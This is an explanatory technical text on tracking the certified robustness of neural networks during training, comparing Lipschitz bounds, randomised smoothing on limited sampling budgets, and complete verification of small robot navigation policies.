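Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, tracked this upper bound and a lower bound during training without a Lipschitz constraint. The lower bound comes from the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the scores with respect to the inputs. The Jacobian's spectral norm at an input is the maximum rate at which the scores can change there, so its largest value over the training set cannot exceed L.

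The first networks had one hidden layer and were trained on MNIST1D, a small dataset of 4,000 training examples with 40 numbers each. With 256 hidden neurons, the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant grew 63-fold during training and the upper bound 66-fold. With 65,536 neurons, the lower bound grew 40-fold and the upper bound only tenfold. In one run of the smaller network, the lower bound rose from 0.37 at initialisation to 9.9 after 10,000 epochs and 19.4 after 50,000.

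The gap between the two bounds grew much larger in a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet for 90 epochs, reaching about 40 orders of magnitude. The upper bound was already around 10²⁷ before training. Even with L at 10²⁷, a margin of 10 would certify a radius of only about 7 × 10⁻²⁷.

Khromov and Singh fitted a power law to the growth of the bounds in the later part of each run. The table shows how much each bound grows, calculated from their exponents, when the number of epochs increases by half, for example from 60 to 90.

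| Network | Dataset and loss | Growth of upper bound | Growth of lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, 256 neurons | MNIST1D, cross-entropy | 1.27× | 1.21× |
| One hidden layer, 256 neurons | MNIST1D, squared error | 1.38× | 1.29× |
| Small convolutional network | CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | 1.09× | 1.12× |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet, cross-entropy | 19× | 1.22× |

The two curves would look much alike in the small networks. Judging by the upper bound, the ResNet50 would seem to have become about twenty times more sensitive over the last 30 epochs, but the steepest response found on real images rose by only 22%.

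The Lipschitz constant L can rise without any loss of robustness. Multiplying the last layer's weights by ten multiplies L and every margin by ten, which leaves the certified radii unchanged. Cross-entropy loss keeps falling as margins grow, so some of the growth in L may be harmless scaling. Such scaling cannot explain all of it, because the bounds on L also grew under squared-error loss, which has target scores of 0 and 1 and so does not keep falling as margins grow. Plots should therefore show the certified radius, or the certified accuracy at a fixed radius, rather than L alone.

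### Which bound follows the network

Khromov and Singh were mainly interested in the effective Lipschitz constant, the steepest response on realistic inputs and their surroundings. They argue that the lower bound tracks it much more closely than the upper bound does. In a toy problem with two inputs, where they could sample the whole input square densely, the steepest response among a million points was 144.2. The lower bound, computed from only 45 training points, was 135.8, and the upper bound was 389.1.

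On larger problems, they searched for steeper points in several ways. For MNIST1D, they evaluated the Jacobian at about a million examples and mixtures of examples, and the maximum was still much closer to the lower bound. For a ResNet18 on ImageNet, they averaged pairs of the 1,000 images with the steepest responses, which raised the distribution of responses by less than a factor of two. For six CIFAR-10 networks, perturbing the training images with a PGD attack changed the lower bound by less than 6% in either direction.

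Only the toy experiment comes close to an exhaustive search. A sample of images can miss a steep region, just as an attack can miss an adversarial example, so the true constant may be well above the lower bound. But even a thousandfold error would be tiny next to 40 orders of magnitude.

In another of their experiments, adding the lower bound to the training loss as a penalty improved the test loss but hardly changed the upper bound, so a monitor based on the upper bound could miss such an improvement. The upper bound was more informative when they compared convolutional networks of the same depth but different widths on CIFAR-100, where both bounds rose and fell with the test loss as width increased. Comparing networks of equal depth removes one large source of slack, though on MNIST1D the upper bound seemed to keep rising at large widths after the lower bound had fallen.

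For an unconstrained network, the upper bound on the Lipschitz constant yields a certificate but can be a worse monitor of training than the lower bound. The lower bound yields no certificate and takes far more computation. Khromov and Singh estimate that evaluating it on all of ImageNet for one checkpoint would take almost as much computation as a full training run, so they used 200,000 images instead. In a test on ResNet18, this underestimated the maximum over the full training set by about 10%.

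An engineer could apply power iteration to the Jacobian without writing out the matrix. Ten rounds on each of 1,000 held-out images would take roughly 20,000 passes, about the same as a 10-step PGD attack on the same images. Neither check gives a guarantee, but PGD measures errors directly, so it is usually the better use of that computation.

### Why the upper bound drifts upwards

Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) write in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* that few studies have addressed how Lipschitz constants evolve during training, and that the problem is still open. Khromov and Singh argue that if the learning rate is η and no gradient has norm greater than B, then T training steps can move the weights by at most ηBT, and they derive an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant that grows in proportion to T. This bound does not explain why the constant grows. Their derivation also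 limits how far apart the scores of any two inputs in the dataset can be, which does not strictly limit the response to a small perturbation.

Luo (2025), in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, models training as a random process, since each update uses a random minibatch, and studies the product of spectral norms directly. Luo and colleagues describe three forces that drive each layer's constant in this model. Expanding the spectral norm to second order shows how three such effects arise:

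- The average gradient may stretch or shrink the direction that the layer already stretches most.
- Minibatch noise also acts along that direction, but its increases and decreases cancel on average.
- Noise in other directions can only raise the spectral norm, to second order.

A layer with two inputs, one output and weights (1, 0) has a spectral norm of 1, the length of its weight vector. Adding noise of +0.1 or −0.1 to the first weight changes the length to 1.1 or 0.9, which average to 1. Adding either to the second weight increases the length to √1.01, or about 1.005. Random steps therefore lengthen the vector on average.

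As training converges, the average gradient shrinks while minibatch noise can persist. This fits Luo's result that the bound grows without limit near convergence. Weight decay works against this growth by pulling weights towards zero.

Small changes in the layers' spectral norms compound with depth. In a plain chain of 50 layers, a 6% rise in every norm increases their product about 18-fold, even if the layers stretch different directions and the network becomes hardly more sensitive. This could explain much of the steep rise in the ResNet50's upper bound.

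### Networks built to have a constant of 1

An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length, so its spectral norm is 1. A product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so multiplying the layers' norms adds no slack between linear layers. The two-input network's certificate was exact for the same reason, since its hidden weights are an orthogonal matrix multiplied by √2.

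In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) use this idea to build image classifiers with up to two billion parameters. An ordinary gradient step would make the weight matrices no longer orthogonal, so they multiply each matrix by a small rotation instead. They approximate the rotation with the first few terms of a series, and at the end of every epoch they replace each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one to remove the accumulated error.

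The rest of the network must not increase distances either. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if it shifts the image, possibly flipping its sign. They therefore mix information between neighbouring positions by shifting some channels one step in each direction. Instead of using ReLUs, they take the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leave the rest unchanged. This preserves a vector's length, whereas a ReLU sets negative entries to zero.

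With L fixed at 1, certified accuracy can change only when the margins do. An image is certified at radius ε if its margin exceeds √2 · ε, so one forward pass per image gives both ordinary accuracy and certified accuracy at every radius. It makes sense to record these just after the matrices have been made orthogonal again. Certified accuracy is still a lower bound on robust accuracy, because the network's output may change more slowly around a particular image than its constant allows.

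These CIFAR-10 results show that it is important to compare networks at several radii. AOL and BRONet are earlier designs that also keep the Lipschitz constant at 1.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Certified at 36/255 (%) | Certified at 72/255 (%) | Certified at 108/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136 | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| BRONet | 68 | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
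| LipNeXt, smaller | 64 | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt, larger | 256 | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |

The larger LipNeXt has higher certified accuracy at 36/255, but at 108/255 the smaller one is 2.6 points higher and AOL is higher than both. Hu and colleagues found that making the network larger still raised ordinary accuracy but lowered certified accuracy, which they attribute to robust overfitting on a small dataset. Adding synthetic training images let them scale further, to a network with 512 million parameters that reached 92.7% ordinary accuracy, 81.7% certified accuracy at 36/255 and 55.8% at 108/255. The earlier drop in certified accuracy showed a loss of robustness that ordinary accuracy would have hidden, though the comparison was between networks of different sizes rather than between epochs of one run.

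### Certified accuracy on ImageNet and its price

Lipschitz certificates were long weakest on ImageNet. The first row below is LiResNet, a 2023 network from an overlapping team. It estimates each block's constant by power iteration and penalises their product during training, rather than fixing the network's constant in advance. All figures are for an ℓ2 radius of 36/255.

| Network | Parameters | Synthetic training images | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
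|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet (2023) | 51 million | No | 45.6 | 35.0 |
| BRONet (2025) | 86 million | No | 49.3 | 37.6 |
| BRONet (2025) | 86 million | Yes | 52.3 | 40.7 |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 1 billion | No | 55.9 | 40.3 |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 2 billion | No | 57.0 | 41.2 |

Hu and colleagues report an improvement of about three points at this radius, which holds for networks trained without synthetic images. But BRONet trained with synthetic images comes within 0.5 points of the largest LipNeXt, with less than a twentieth as many parameters. The gain is clearer at ε = 1, a common radius for randomised smoothing, the rival ℓ2 certificate. The largest LipNeXt certified 22.4% of images at that radius, compared with 14.2% for LiResNet.

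The constraint still lowers ordinary accuracy considerably. An unconstrained ResNet50 with about 25 million parameters correctly classifies roughly 76% of ImageNet's validation images, while the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt reaches 57.0%. Training for the larger radius of 1 reduces this to 41.0%. The drop is much smaller on CIFAR-10, where the 92.7% reached with synthetic images is only a few points below the accuracy of ordinary networks.

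## Certifying checkpoints by randomised smoothing on a sampling budget

Like a Lipschitz bound, randomised smoothing gives ℓ2 certificates, but it works with any architecture because it needs only the network's predictions on many noisy copies of an image. Published evaluations use up to 100,000 copies per image, which is far too many for a check after every epoch. A few hundred images with 100 to 1,000 copies each can separate checkpoints whose certified accuracy differs by several percentage points, but only if the engineer compares them on the same images and at a radius small enough to certify with so few copies.

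### From votes to a radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any base classifier f and define a smoothed classifier g. Its answer at x is the class that f gives most often when random Gaussian noise changes x:

g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P(f(x + η) = c), with η drawn from N(0, σ²I)

The procedure adds separate noise with standard deviation σ to each input value. There is no formula for the probability that a neural network predicts a given class under this noise, so the procedure estimates it by sampling.

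1. Run f on a small batch of noisy copies of x and note the most common class, A.
2. Run f on n fresh noisy copies and count the votes for A.
3. From the count, compute a number p that lies below A's true probability with a chosen confidence, here 99.9%.
4. If p is above ½, certify g's answer for every perturbation shorter than R. Otherwise abstain.

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It is 0 at p = 0.5, 1.28 at 0.9 and 2.33 at 0.99, so with σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9 the radius is 0.64. Step 3 normally uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, the probability at which a count this high or higher would occur one time in a thousand.

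The formula comes from asking how badly f could behave. An attacker who moves x by a distance d moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. Cohen and colleagues show that, among all classifiers that give A on a share p of the original cloud, the worst one has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's move. After the move, that classifier still gives A on a share

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, moving the input by 0.25 leaves the class with at least 78% of the votes, and a majority is guaranteed only for moves smaller than 0.64. No method that uses only p can certify a larger radius.

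The two-input network from the earlier sections classifies correctly when x₂ is above 0.25 and x₁ + x₂ is above 0.5. At the input (0.5, 0.5) with σ = 0.1, about 99.4% of noisy copies satisfy both conditions. This gives a certified radius of 0.25, the same as the Lipschitz certificate. Estimating the percentage from samples lowers the radius to at most 0.15 with 100 copies, typically about 0.21 with 1,000, and about 0.245 with 100,000.

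### The certificate belongs to another classifier

All of this applies to the smoothed model g, but the engineer is training f. Like Webb and colleagues' random perturbations, Gaussian noise can miss a weak spot in f that an attacker would find. Because g takes a majority vote over noisy inputs, it is robust there even though f is not. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (2026) lists this as a key limitation and gives physics simulation as an example where the smoothed output cannot replace the original.

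Anyone who wants the guarantee must therefore deploy g, which needs many passes per prediction and has lower ordinary accuracy. Cohen and colleagues report these figures for ImageNet, choosing the best noise level for each radius.

| ℓ2 radius | Noise level σ | Ordinary accuracy of g (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67 | 49 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57 | 37 |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57 | 19 |
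| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44 | 12 |

Raising the noise level σ extends the certified radius but lowers accuracy, so certified curves from different epochs are comparable only if σ stays fixed.

The votes also depend on how well f classifies noisy inputs. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) shows that certified accuracy drops sharply when the base network has trained only on unmodified images. A smoothed curve is therefore most useful for runs that include noise in training. Adversarially trained networks are a partial exception. *Towards Bridging the gap between Empirical and Certified Robustness against Adversarial Examples* concludes that certified robustness and robustness to attacks are closely related, based on results such as the better certificates of early-stopped networks. However, this correlation gives no guarantee for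 f.

### How far a given number of copies can reach

Even if every sampled copy votes for the same class, a few unsampled copies might vote for another. With n unanimous votes and a failure probability of 0.001, the bound is p = 0.001^(1/n). This is 0.933 for 100 copies and 0.99993 for 100,000. The table gives the radii for these bounds and for the case where 90% of the copies agree.

| Noisy copies | Radius if all agree | Radius if 90% agree |
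|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ | 0.76σ |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 1.11σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 1.23σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 1.26σ |
| No limit | No limit | 1.28σ |

Large samples matter most for images where the network gives nearly all noisy copies the same label. At 90% agreement, 1,000 copies give 87% of the radius that unlimited sampling would. But at σ = 0.25, 100 copies cannot certify a radius above 0.375 even if all of them get the same label, so certified accuracy at radius 0.5 would be zero for every checkpoint.

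Randomised smoothing with the standard budget of up to 100,000 noisy copies per image is too slow to use during training. Cohen and colleagues took about 110 seconds per ImageNet image, and Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *RRISE* that all 50,000 validation images would therefore take more than 1,500 GPU-hours. Even 300 images would take about nine hours per checkpoint. On CIFAR-10, certifying 300 images with 100,000 copies each takes 30 million forward passes, as many as the forward and backward passes in 300 epochs of ordinary training. With 1,000 copies, it takes as many passes as three epochs. With 100 copies, it takes 30,000 passes, somewhat more than the 21,000 of a 10-step PGD attack on 1,000 images.

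### Comparing two checkpoints on a few hundred images

A small sample can rank two checkpoints wrongly because the confidence bound underestimates the robustness of some networks more than others. To certify a radius equal to σ, the true probability of the top class must be above 84.1%. With 100 noisy copies of an image, the bound reaches that level only if at least 95 of them are assigned to the top class. An image whose true probability is 90% passes this test only about 6% of the time, even though 90% is above the threshold. With 1,000 copies, the test requires about 877 to be assigned to the top class, and the same image passes 99% of the time.

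Suppose checkpoint A correctly classifies 90% of the noisy copies of each image for 60% of the images, while checkpoint B correctly classifies 99% of the copies for 50% of the images. Neither can certify its remaining images. A has the higher certified accuracy at radius σ, but the measured figures depend on the sample.

| Measurement at radius σ | Checkpoint A (%) | Checkpoint B (%) |
|---|---|---|
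| Unlimited copies | 60 | 50 |
| 1,000 copies, with confidence bound | 60 | 50 |
| 100 copies, with confidence bound | 3 | 50 |
| 100 copies, raw share of votes | 58 | 50 |

In the last row, an image counts whenever more than 84.1% of its votes agree, with no confidence bound applied. The result is an estimate, not a certificate, but it restores the correct order of the checkpoints with no extra compute. An engineer short of compute could plot this estimate for every checkpoint and certify only the one with the highest estimate.

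Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, use a similar shortcut. They train a second network to predict the best noise level for each image, so they need to know which of several noise levels gives each training image the largest radius. They put a rough estimate from only 100 copies into the radius formula and report minimal loss in the final system's performance. They rank noise levels for a single network, which is similar to ranking checkpoints but not the same task.

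The choice of images adds error that extra copies cannot remove. On 300 images, a certified accuracy of 50% has a standard error of 2.9 percentage points. If two checkpoints were each tested on a separate random set of 300, the difference in their certified accuracy would have a standard error of 4.1 points, and a real gap of five points could easily go unnoticed. For a fixed number of passes, adding images is therefore usually better than adding copies, as long as the radius stays below the ceiling.

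Using the same images for both checkpoints, as in early stopping, helps much more. Suppose the checkpoints differ in certified status on only 18 of the 300 images, with 14 certified only for A and 4 only for B. A then leads by 3.3 points, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 3% of the time if neither checkpoint were better. Using the same random noise for both checkpoints removes a little more of the variation.

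*Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) measured the benefit of pairing in a different setting, the error rates of language models on mathematics problems. It compared recipes for allocating compute to each answer, and paired comparisons ranked them more than twenty times faster than certifying each recipe separately.

Wrong certificates hardly affect the comparison. With a failure probability of 0.001 per image, the expected number of wrong certificates among 300 images is at most 0.3, or 0.1% of the images.

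### Stopping when the votes suffice

Using the same number of samples for every image wastes forward passes on easy ones. If only a checkpoint's certified accuracy at one radius matters, sampling can stop as soon as the votes settle whether an image counts towards that accuracy. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) studies how to use the fewest samples that still preserve the statistical guarantee. Checking an ordinary confidence bound after every batch would break the guarantee, because each check is another chance to stop on votes that are favourable only by chance.

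A sequential test avoids this by treating the votes as a series of bets against the claim that the image fails. For a radius of σ, the claim is that the top class has a probability of at most 84.1%. The test starts with a stake of 1 and might bet that the probability is really 95%:

- A vote for the top class multiplies the stake by 0.95/0.841, or about 1.13.
- Any other vote multiplies it by 0.05/0.159, or about 0.32.

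If the claim is true, the stake does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 1,000 is at most 0.001. The test can therefore certify the image as soon as the stake reaches 1,000, however often the engineer checks. If the votes are unanimous, this takes 57 copies. If the true probability is 95%, it takes about 120 copies on average.

The bet has to suit the image. If the true probability is 90%, a bet on 90% would succeed after about 480 copies, but a bet on 95% loses money over time, so the test may never finish. Cullen, Montague and Rubinstein (2026), in *Halt Fast! Early Stopping for Certified Robustness*, train a small model to predict a suitable starting point for each image. They report using 20 times fewer copies than traditional methods, with similar certified accuracy. If a traditional method used 100,000 copies per image, that reduction would still leave about 5,000.

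Adaptive sampling saves much less in some comparisons. Park and colleagues compared two adaptive methods on CIFAR-10 with a fixed budget of 10,000 copies, and the methods used 5,883 and 7,281 copies on average. Both tried to estimate each image's radius closely, which takes more samples than a yes-or-no answer at one radius.

If the engineer fixes the bet in advance, a sequential test needs no preparation for a new checkpoint, which is useful for a training monitor. Images near the threshold still need many copies, so a practical version would cap the number of copies per image and count unresolved images as not certified.

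### Sharing work between images and checkpoints

Park and colleagues' method, RRISE, avoids sampling for new images. They train a surrogate, a copy of the network with a retrained final part, to predict the results of the vote from the unmodified image, using vote counts from thousands of noisy copies of each training image. On separate calibration images, they measure how far the surrogate overestimates the top-class probability, and choose a correction δ large enough to cover most of these errors. For an image with predicted top-class probability q, the radius is σ · Φ⁻¹(q − δ).

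On CIFAR-10, RRISE correctly classified 70.26% of images and certified them at a positive radius, compared with 70.88% when using 10,000 noisy copies per image. The gap was at most 0.84 percentage points across four datasets. But the main comparison allowed every method a failure probability of 25%, 250 times the usual 0.1%.

The preparation is the greater obstacle during training, because RRISE needs fewer passes than fixed sampling only after about 50,000 to 100,000 images with the same base network. A monitor evaluates a few hundred images per checkpoint, and each new checkpoint would need a new surrogate.

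Lin and colleagues' Laplace-bridged smoothing, which needs no surrogate, treats the network's internal features as a linear function of the noise around each image. This gives an approximate distribution of the class scores without running the network on noisy copies of the image. A second approximation converts this into a distribution over class probabilities, which takes little computation to sample from. Lin and colleagues report that the method cuts computation per image nearly tenfold and runs up to 494 times faster on small devices.

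The confidence bound in this method covers only sampling error, so the radius can still be too large if the linear approximation overstates the top class's probability. Lin and colleagues justify the method theoretically, but they derive the linear step for small perturbations, and noise at σ = 0.25 on a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 colour values has a typical length of about 14. The approximation could still be useful for ranking checkpoints if its errors are similar across them.

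Incremental randomised smoothing, a method by Ugare and colleagues (2024), is closer to what a training monitor needs. It reuses certificates from one network to certify a slightly changed version of it. Let ζ be the probability that the two networks give different answers on the same noisy copy. The new network's top-class probability then satisfies

p_new ≥ p_old − ζ

It takes few samples to show that a rare event, such as disagreement between two similar networks, is rare. Suppose sampling 100,000 noisy copies of an input has shown that p_old ≥ 0.95, which gives a certified radius of 1.64σ. If the old and new networks then agree on all of 1,000 copies, their disagreement rate ζ is at most 0.007 and the new network has a certified radius of 1.58σ. Certifying the new network from scratch with 1,000 copies, 95% of which it puts in the same class, would give a radius of only 1.44σ.

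The advantage disappears quickly as the networks diverge. If they differ on 20 of the 1,000 copies, the upper bound on ζ rises to 0.038 and the radius drops to 1.36σ, which is smaller than certifying from scratch would give. Lin and colleagues describe the method as a way to speed up certification after post-processing a finished network, where changes can be small. Consecutive checkpoints may also be similar enough late in training, when the learning rate is low, but probably not early on. Each reused certificate also adds to the total failure probability, so in a long chain of checkpoints, some need to be certified from scratch.

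### Proxy certificates with a guarantee on average

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) replaces the certificate for most images with a test that compares the network's confidence on one noisy copy of the image with a threshold.

1. Take 200 to 500 unlabelled calibration images and run the full smoothing certificate on each.
2. Add noise once to each image and record the network's score for the predicted class.
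3. Find the lowest threshold at which the test approves few enough images that the full certificate did not certify.
4. For each new image, approve the prediction if the score on one noisy copy exceeds this threshold.

The third step has to allow for an attacker who moves the image before the test adds noise. If the permitted rate of false approvals is α and the radius is r, the calibration uses the stricter rate

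α_r = Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ)

With α = 5% and σ = 0.5, this is 1.60% at r = 0.25 and 0.41% at r = 0.5. At r = 0.5, the method cannot approve anything with fewer than 244 calibration images.

On ImageNet with a ResNet-50 and a radius of 0.14, the proxy approved 56.1% of images, while the full certificate with 2,000 passes per image certified 70.1%. False approvals made up 2.29% of all images, or about 4% of the approved ones. Approval takes one pass and predicting the class by a vote over noisy copies takes another 50, so the proxy uses 51 passes per image, 39 times fewer than the full certificate. Running the full certificate on every image that the proxy rejects recovers the missing certificates, but raises the average to 829 passes per image.

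The proxy's guarantee holds only on average, so it is weaker than that of ordinary smoothing, where the failure probability of 0.001 applies to each image separately. The proxy's 5% applies to the whole stream of images, so the test may wrongly approve a particular image almost every time. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.12, about 6% of all approvals were false, but the figure was 12% for cats and 3.8% for ships. A system used mostly on images of cats would therefore have an error rate above the average.

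This weakness matters less for a monitoring curve, which is an average over images. The guarantee also gives a lower bound on the curve. If the proxy approves 56.1% of images and at most 5% of all images are false approvals, at least 51.1% are robust, on average over calibration sets. This bound is well below the 70.1% from the full certificate, and the gap grows with the radius. At a radius of 0.5, the proxy approved 29.0% of images and the full certificate 54.7%.

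The gap can distort comparisons between networks. Zargarbashi and colleagues also tested a vision transformer with a denoising model in front of it. The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet.

| Radius | ResNet-50, full (%) | Transformer, full (%) | ResNet-50, proxy (%) | Transformer, proxy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.00 | 59.42 | 56.78 | 59.62 |
| 0.25 | 53.61 | 55.23 | 41.70 | 46.96 |
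| 0.50 | 47.62 | 51.60 | 28.04 | 34.04 |

The proxy ranks the networks in the same order as the full certificate at radii 0.25 and 0.50, but at 0.25 it triples the transformer's lead. It reverses the order at radius 0, though the full certificates at that radius are too close to show which network is better.

The main problem with using the proxy during training is that it must be recalibrated for each checkpoint. A threshold set for one checkpoint carries no guarantee for the next, because the new network's scores and weak spots are different. Fully certifying 300 calibration images at 2,000 passes each takes 600,000 passes, which already gives a certified accuracy on those images. The proxy can then extend the measurement to more images, but its threshold adds variation. When Zargarbashi and colleagues repeated the calibration on CIFAR-10 with 500 random sets of 500 images, the approved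 share at radius 0.12 had a standard deviation of 3.9 points. That is more than the 2.9-point standard error of measuring 300 images directly, although keeping the same calibration images for every checkpoint should cancel some of the variation.

A variant called ProxC-A needs less compute and no full certificates. It is calibrated on how often the network's answer changes on a single noisy copy of an image, and it takes both the predicted class and the approval from one noisy pass. On attacked CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.25, it approved 28.8%, about the same as the main version's 27.8%. Recalibrating it for each checkpoint and testing a few thousand images would take fewer passes than the usual PGD check. Its guarantee covers the randomised answer, not a fixed prediction. The approved share also depends on how well the network's confidence separates stable answers from unstable ones,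 so it could change even if robustness did not. Zargarbashi and colleagues describe robustness monitoring as a suitable use for proxy certificates, but they tested only frozen networks.

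## Selecting robot navigation policies with a complete verifier

Complete verification is far too slow to monitor the training of an image classifier, but some of the networks that steer robots have only a few dozen neurons. In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022) ran a complete verifier on 780 such networks, both to choose the best one and to compare copies from different stages of training. They checked safety properties, such as never driving into an obstacle straight ahead. Each property covers a region of inputs with no reference input at its centre, so these proofs are not robustness certificates around single inputs. The computation is much the same, though, because the verifier still has to show that one output score cannot exceed another.

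### The robot and its policies

The robot, a small wheeled research platform called Turtlebot 3, has to reach a target without a map. Its policy, the network that chooses each action, has nine inputs: seven distance readings from laser beams spaced 30° apart, plus the angle and distance to the target. Two layers of 16 ReLUs each turn these inputs into three scores, one each for moving forward 5 cm, turning left 30° and turning right 30°. The robot takes the action with the highest score. An earlier design had 64 neurons per layer, but Amir and colleagues found that 16 gave similar accuracy and made verification faster.

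Amir and colleagues trained the policies in a simulator using reinforcement learning, or trial and error guided by rewards. A policy received a reward for approaching the target, a small penalty at every step, and +1 for arriving or −1 for a collision. They compared three training algorithms. DDQN learns to predict how much future reward each action will bring. Reinforce adjusts the probabilities of the actions directly. PPO does this too, but it also uses a second network to estimate future reward and limits how far each update can change the policy.

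Each algorithm ran with 52 random seeds, and each seed produced five saved policies, taken after different numbers of training episodes, for a total of 260 policies per algorithm. All 780 policies across the three algorithms had a success rate of at least 96% during training, so success rate was almost no help in choosing among them.

### Turning a collision into a query

Three of the six properties concern collisions with an obstacle straight ahead, slightly to the left or slightly to the right. The other three concern loops in which the robot turns on the spot forever, either alternating between right and left or turning full circles in one direction.

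A query to the verifier specifies a region of inputs and a condition on the outputs that would count as a fault. For an obstacle straight ahead, the region is as follows, with laser distances in metres and the angle rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

| Input | Allowed values | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| x₃, the central beam | 0.135 to 0.185 | An obstacle is directly ahead |
| x₀, x₁, x₂, x₄, x₅, x₆, the other beams | 0.2 to 1 | The robot has room to turn |
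| x₇, angle to the target | 0 to 1 | The target may be in any direction |
| x₈, distance to the target | 0.2 to 1 | The robot has not yet arrived |

No reading can be below 0.135, because the sensor sits at the centre of the robot. If the obstacle is within 0.185, moving forward leads to a collision in at most two steps. With y₀, y₁ and y₂ as the scores for forward, left and right, the fault is

y₀ > y₁ and y₀ > y₂

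The verifier, Marabou, either returns an input in the region that satisfies this condition or proves that there is none. The quantity that matters is a kind of margin, the better turning score minus the forward score:

D(x) = max(y₁, y₂) − y₀

The policy is safe if D stays positive over the whole region.

Amir and colleagues counted only clear violations, where the forward score exceeds every other score by more than a slack γ. The three algorithms produce scores on different scales, so they sampled about 4,000 decisions and set γ for each algorithm at the 75th percentile of the gaps between the best and second-best scores. This gave 0.042 for DDQN, 1.904 for Reinforce and 4.821 for PPO. Every reported violation is therefore a confident mistake. But passing does not prove that a policy never collides, because it could still drive into the obstacle when the forward score leads by less than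 γ.

The loop properties involve several decisions in a row. The robot turns by exactly the angle between two beams, so a right turn shifts every reading one place along and adds only one new reading. Simple equations can then link each input to the next. A right turn followed by a left turn brings the robot back to where it started, and since the policy always makes the same choice in the same situation, the robot will repeat the two turns forever. Checking for this loop requires two copies of the network. A full circle takes 12 turns, so checking for it requires 12 linked copies, with 384 ReLUs instead of the 32 in a single copy.

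### Two survivors

Checking six properties for each of 780 policies takes 4,680 queries. The table shows how many of each algorithm's 260 policies violated each property, with the number of unresolved queries in brackets.

| Property | Decisions per query | DDQN | Reinforce | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision ahead | 1 | 248 | 254 | 197 |
| Collision on the left | 1 | 259 | 255 | 196 |
| Collision on the right | 1 | 258 | 252 | 207 |
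| Alternating loop | 2 | 260 | 145 | 214 (1) |
| Left circle | 12 | 56 (127) | 5 (70) | 26 (36) |
| Right circle | 12 | 56 (143) | 120 (43) | 30 (32) |

The verifier found at least one collision fault in 752 policies, including all 260 trained with DDQN. Checking the loop properties eliminated 26 of the remaining 28, and the two that passed were both trained with PPO. Amir and colleagues also ran policies on a physical Turtlebot and confirmed that those the verifier had rejected collided or got stuck.

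They then compared how cautious the two remaining policies were. They used the verifier to check whether each policy could choose to move forward with an obstacle at a given distance ahead, and narrowed down the shortest such distance by binary search. It was slightly more than 0.42 m for one policy and 0.88 m for the other. The less cautious policy tends to take shorter routes, and the more cautious one may fail to reach a target close to an obstacle.

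The collision queries usually finished within seconds, so an engineer could run all three on every saved copy of a policy. The alternating-loop queries usually took minutes, and the full-circle queries a few hours. Of all the queries, 9.6% reached the 12-hour limit without giving an answer. These were all full-circle queries, about 29% of that group, and together they used roughly 5,400 hours of computation.

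A violation shows that a dangerous input exists, but not how often the robot will encounter one. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured the size of the dangerous region on a simpler task, in which an agent crosses a grid with obstacles. They took 25 policies, from five seeds, that had each made about 120,000 moves in testing without a collision. Their verifier splits the input region into smaller and smaller boxes and adds up the volume of the unsafe ones. For every seed it found unsafe inputs, covering between 0.05% and 0.09% of the region. When the agents started close to these inputs, they collided in about 1% to 2% of runs. When almost every policy fails a yes-or-no test, as on the Turtlebot, the unsafe percentage of the input region is more useful for ranking them.

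### Properties lost during training

Amir and colleagues used the five copies from each seed to check whether a policy that had learned a property kept it. For the two full-circle properties, they counted the cases where one copy satisfied a property and a copy with more training violated it. They found 21 such cases for DDQN, 10 for Reinforce and one for PPO. Success rates would not have revealed these losses, since every copy involved succeeded at least 96% of the time.

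Losses were rarer with PPO, which had a single case, even in proportion to the number of violations. The 260 policies per algorithm had 112 violations of these two properties with DDQN, 125 with Reinforce and 56 with PPO. Amir and colleagues consider PPO's result unsurprising because the algorithm limits how much the policy can change in one update.

The true numbers may be higher, because the verifier left more than half of DDQN's full-circle queries unresolved, compared with 13% of PPO's, and some of these may be losses. A yes-or-no result also does not show how much a policy has changed. A policy loses the property if its worst score difference moves from just inside the permitted limit to just outside, even though its behaviour has hardly changed. Recording the worst-case value of D for each copy would distinguish a small decline from a large one. For the collision properties, a few extra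 queries with different values of γ would be enough to estimate this value.

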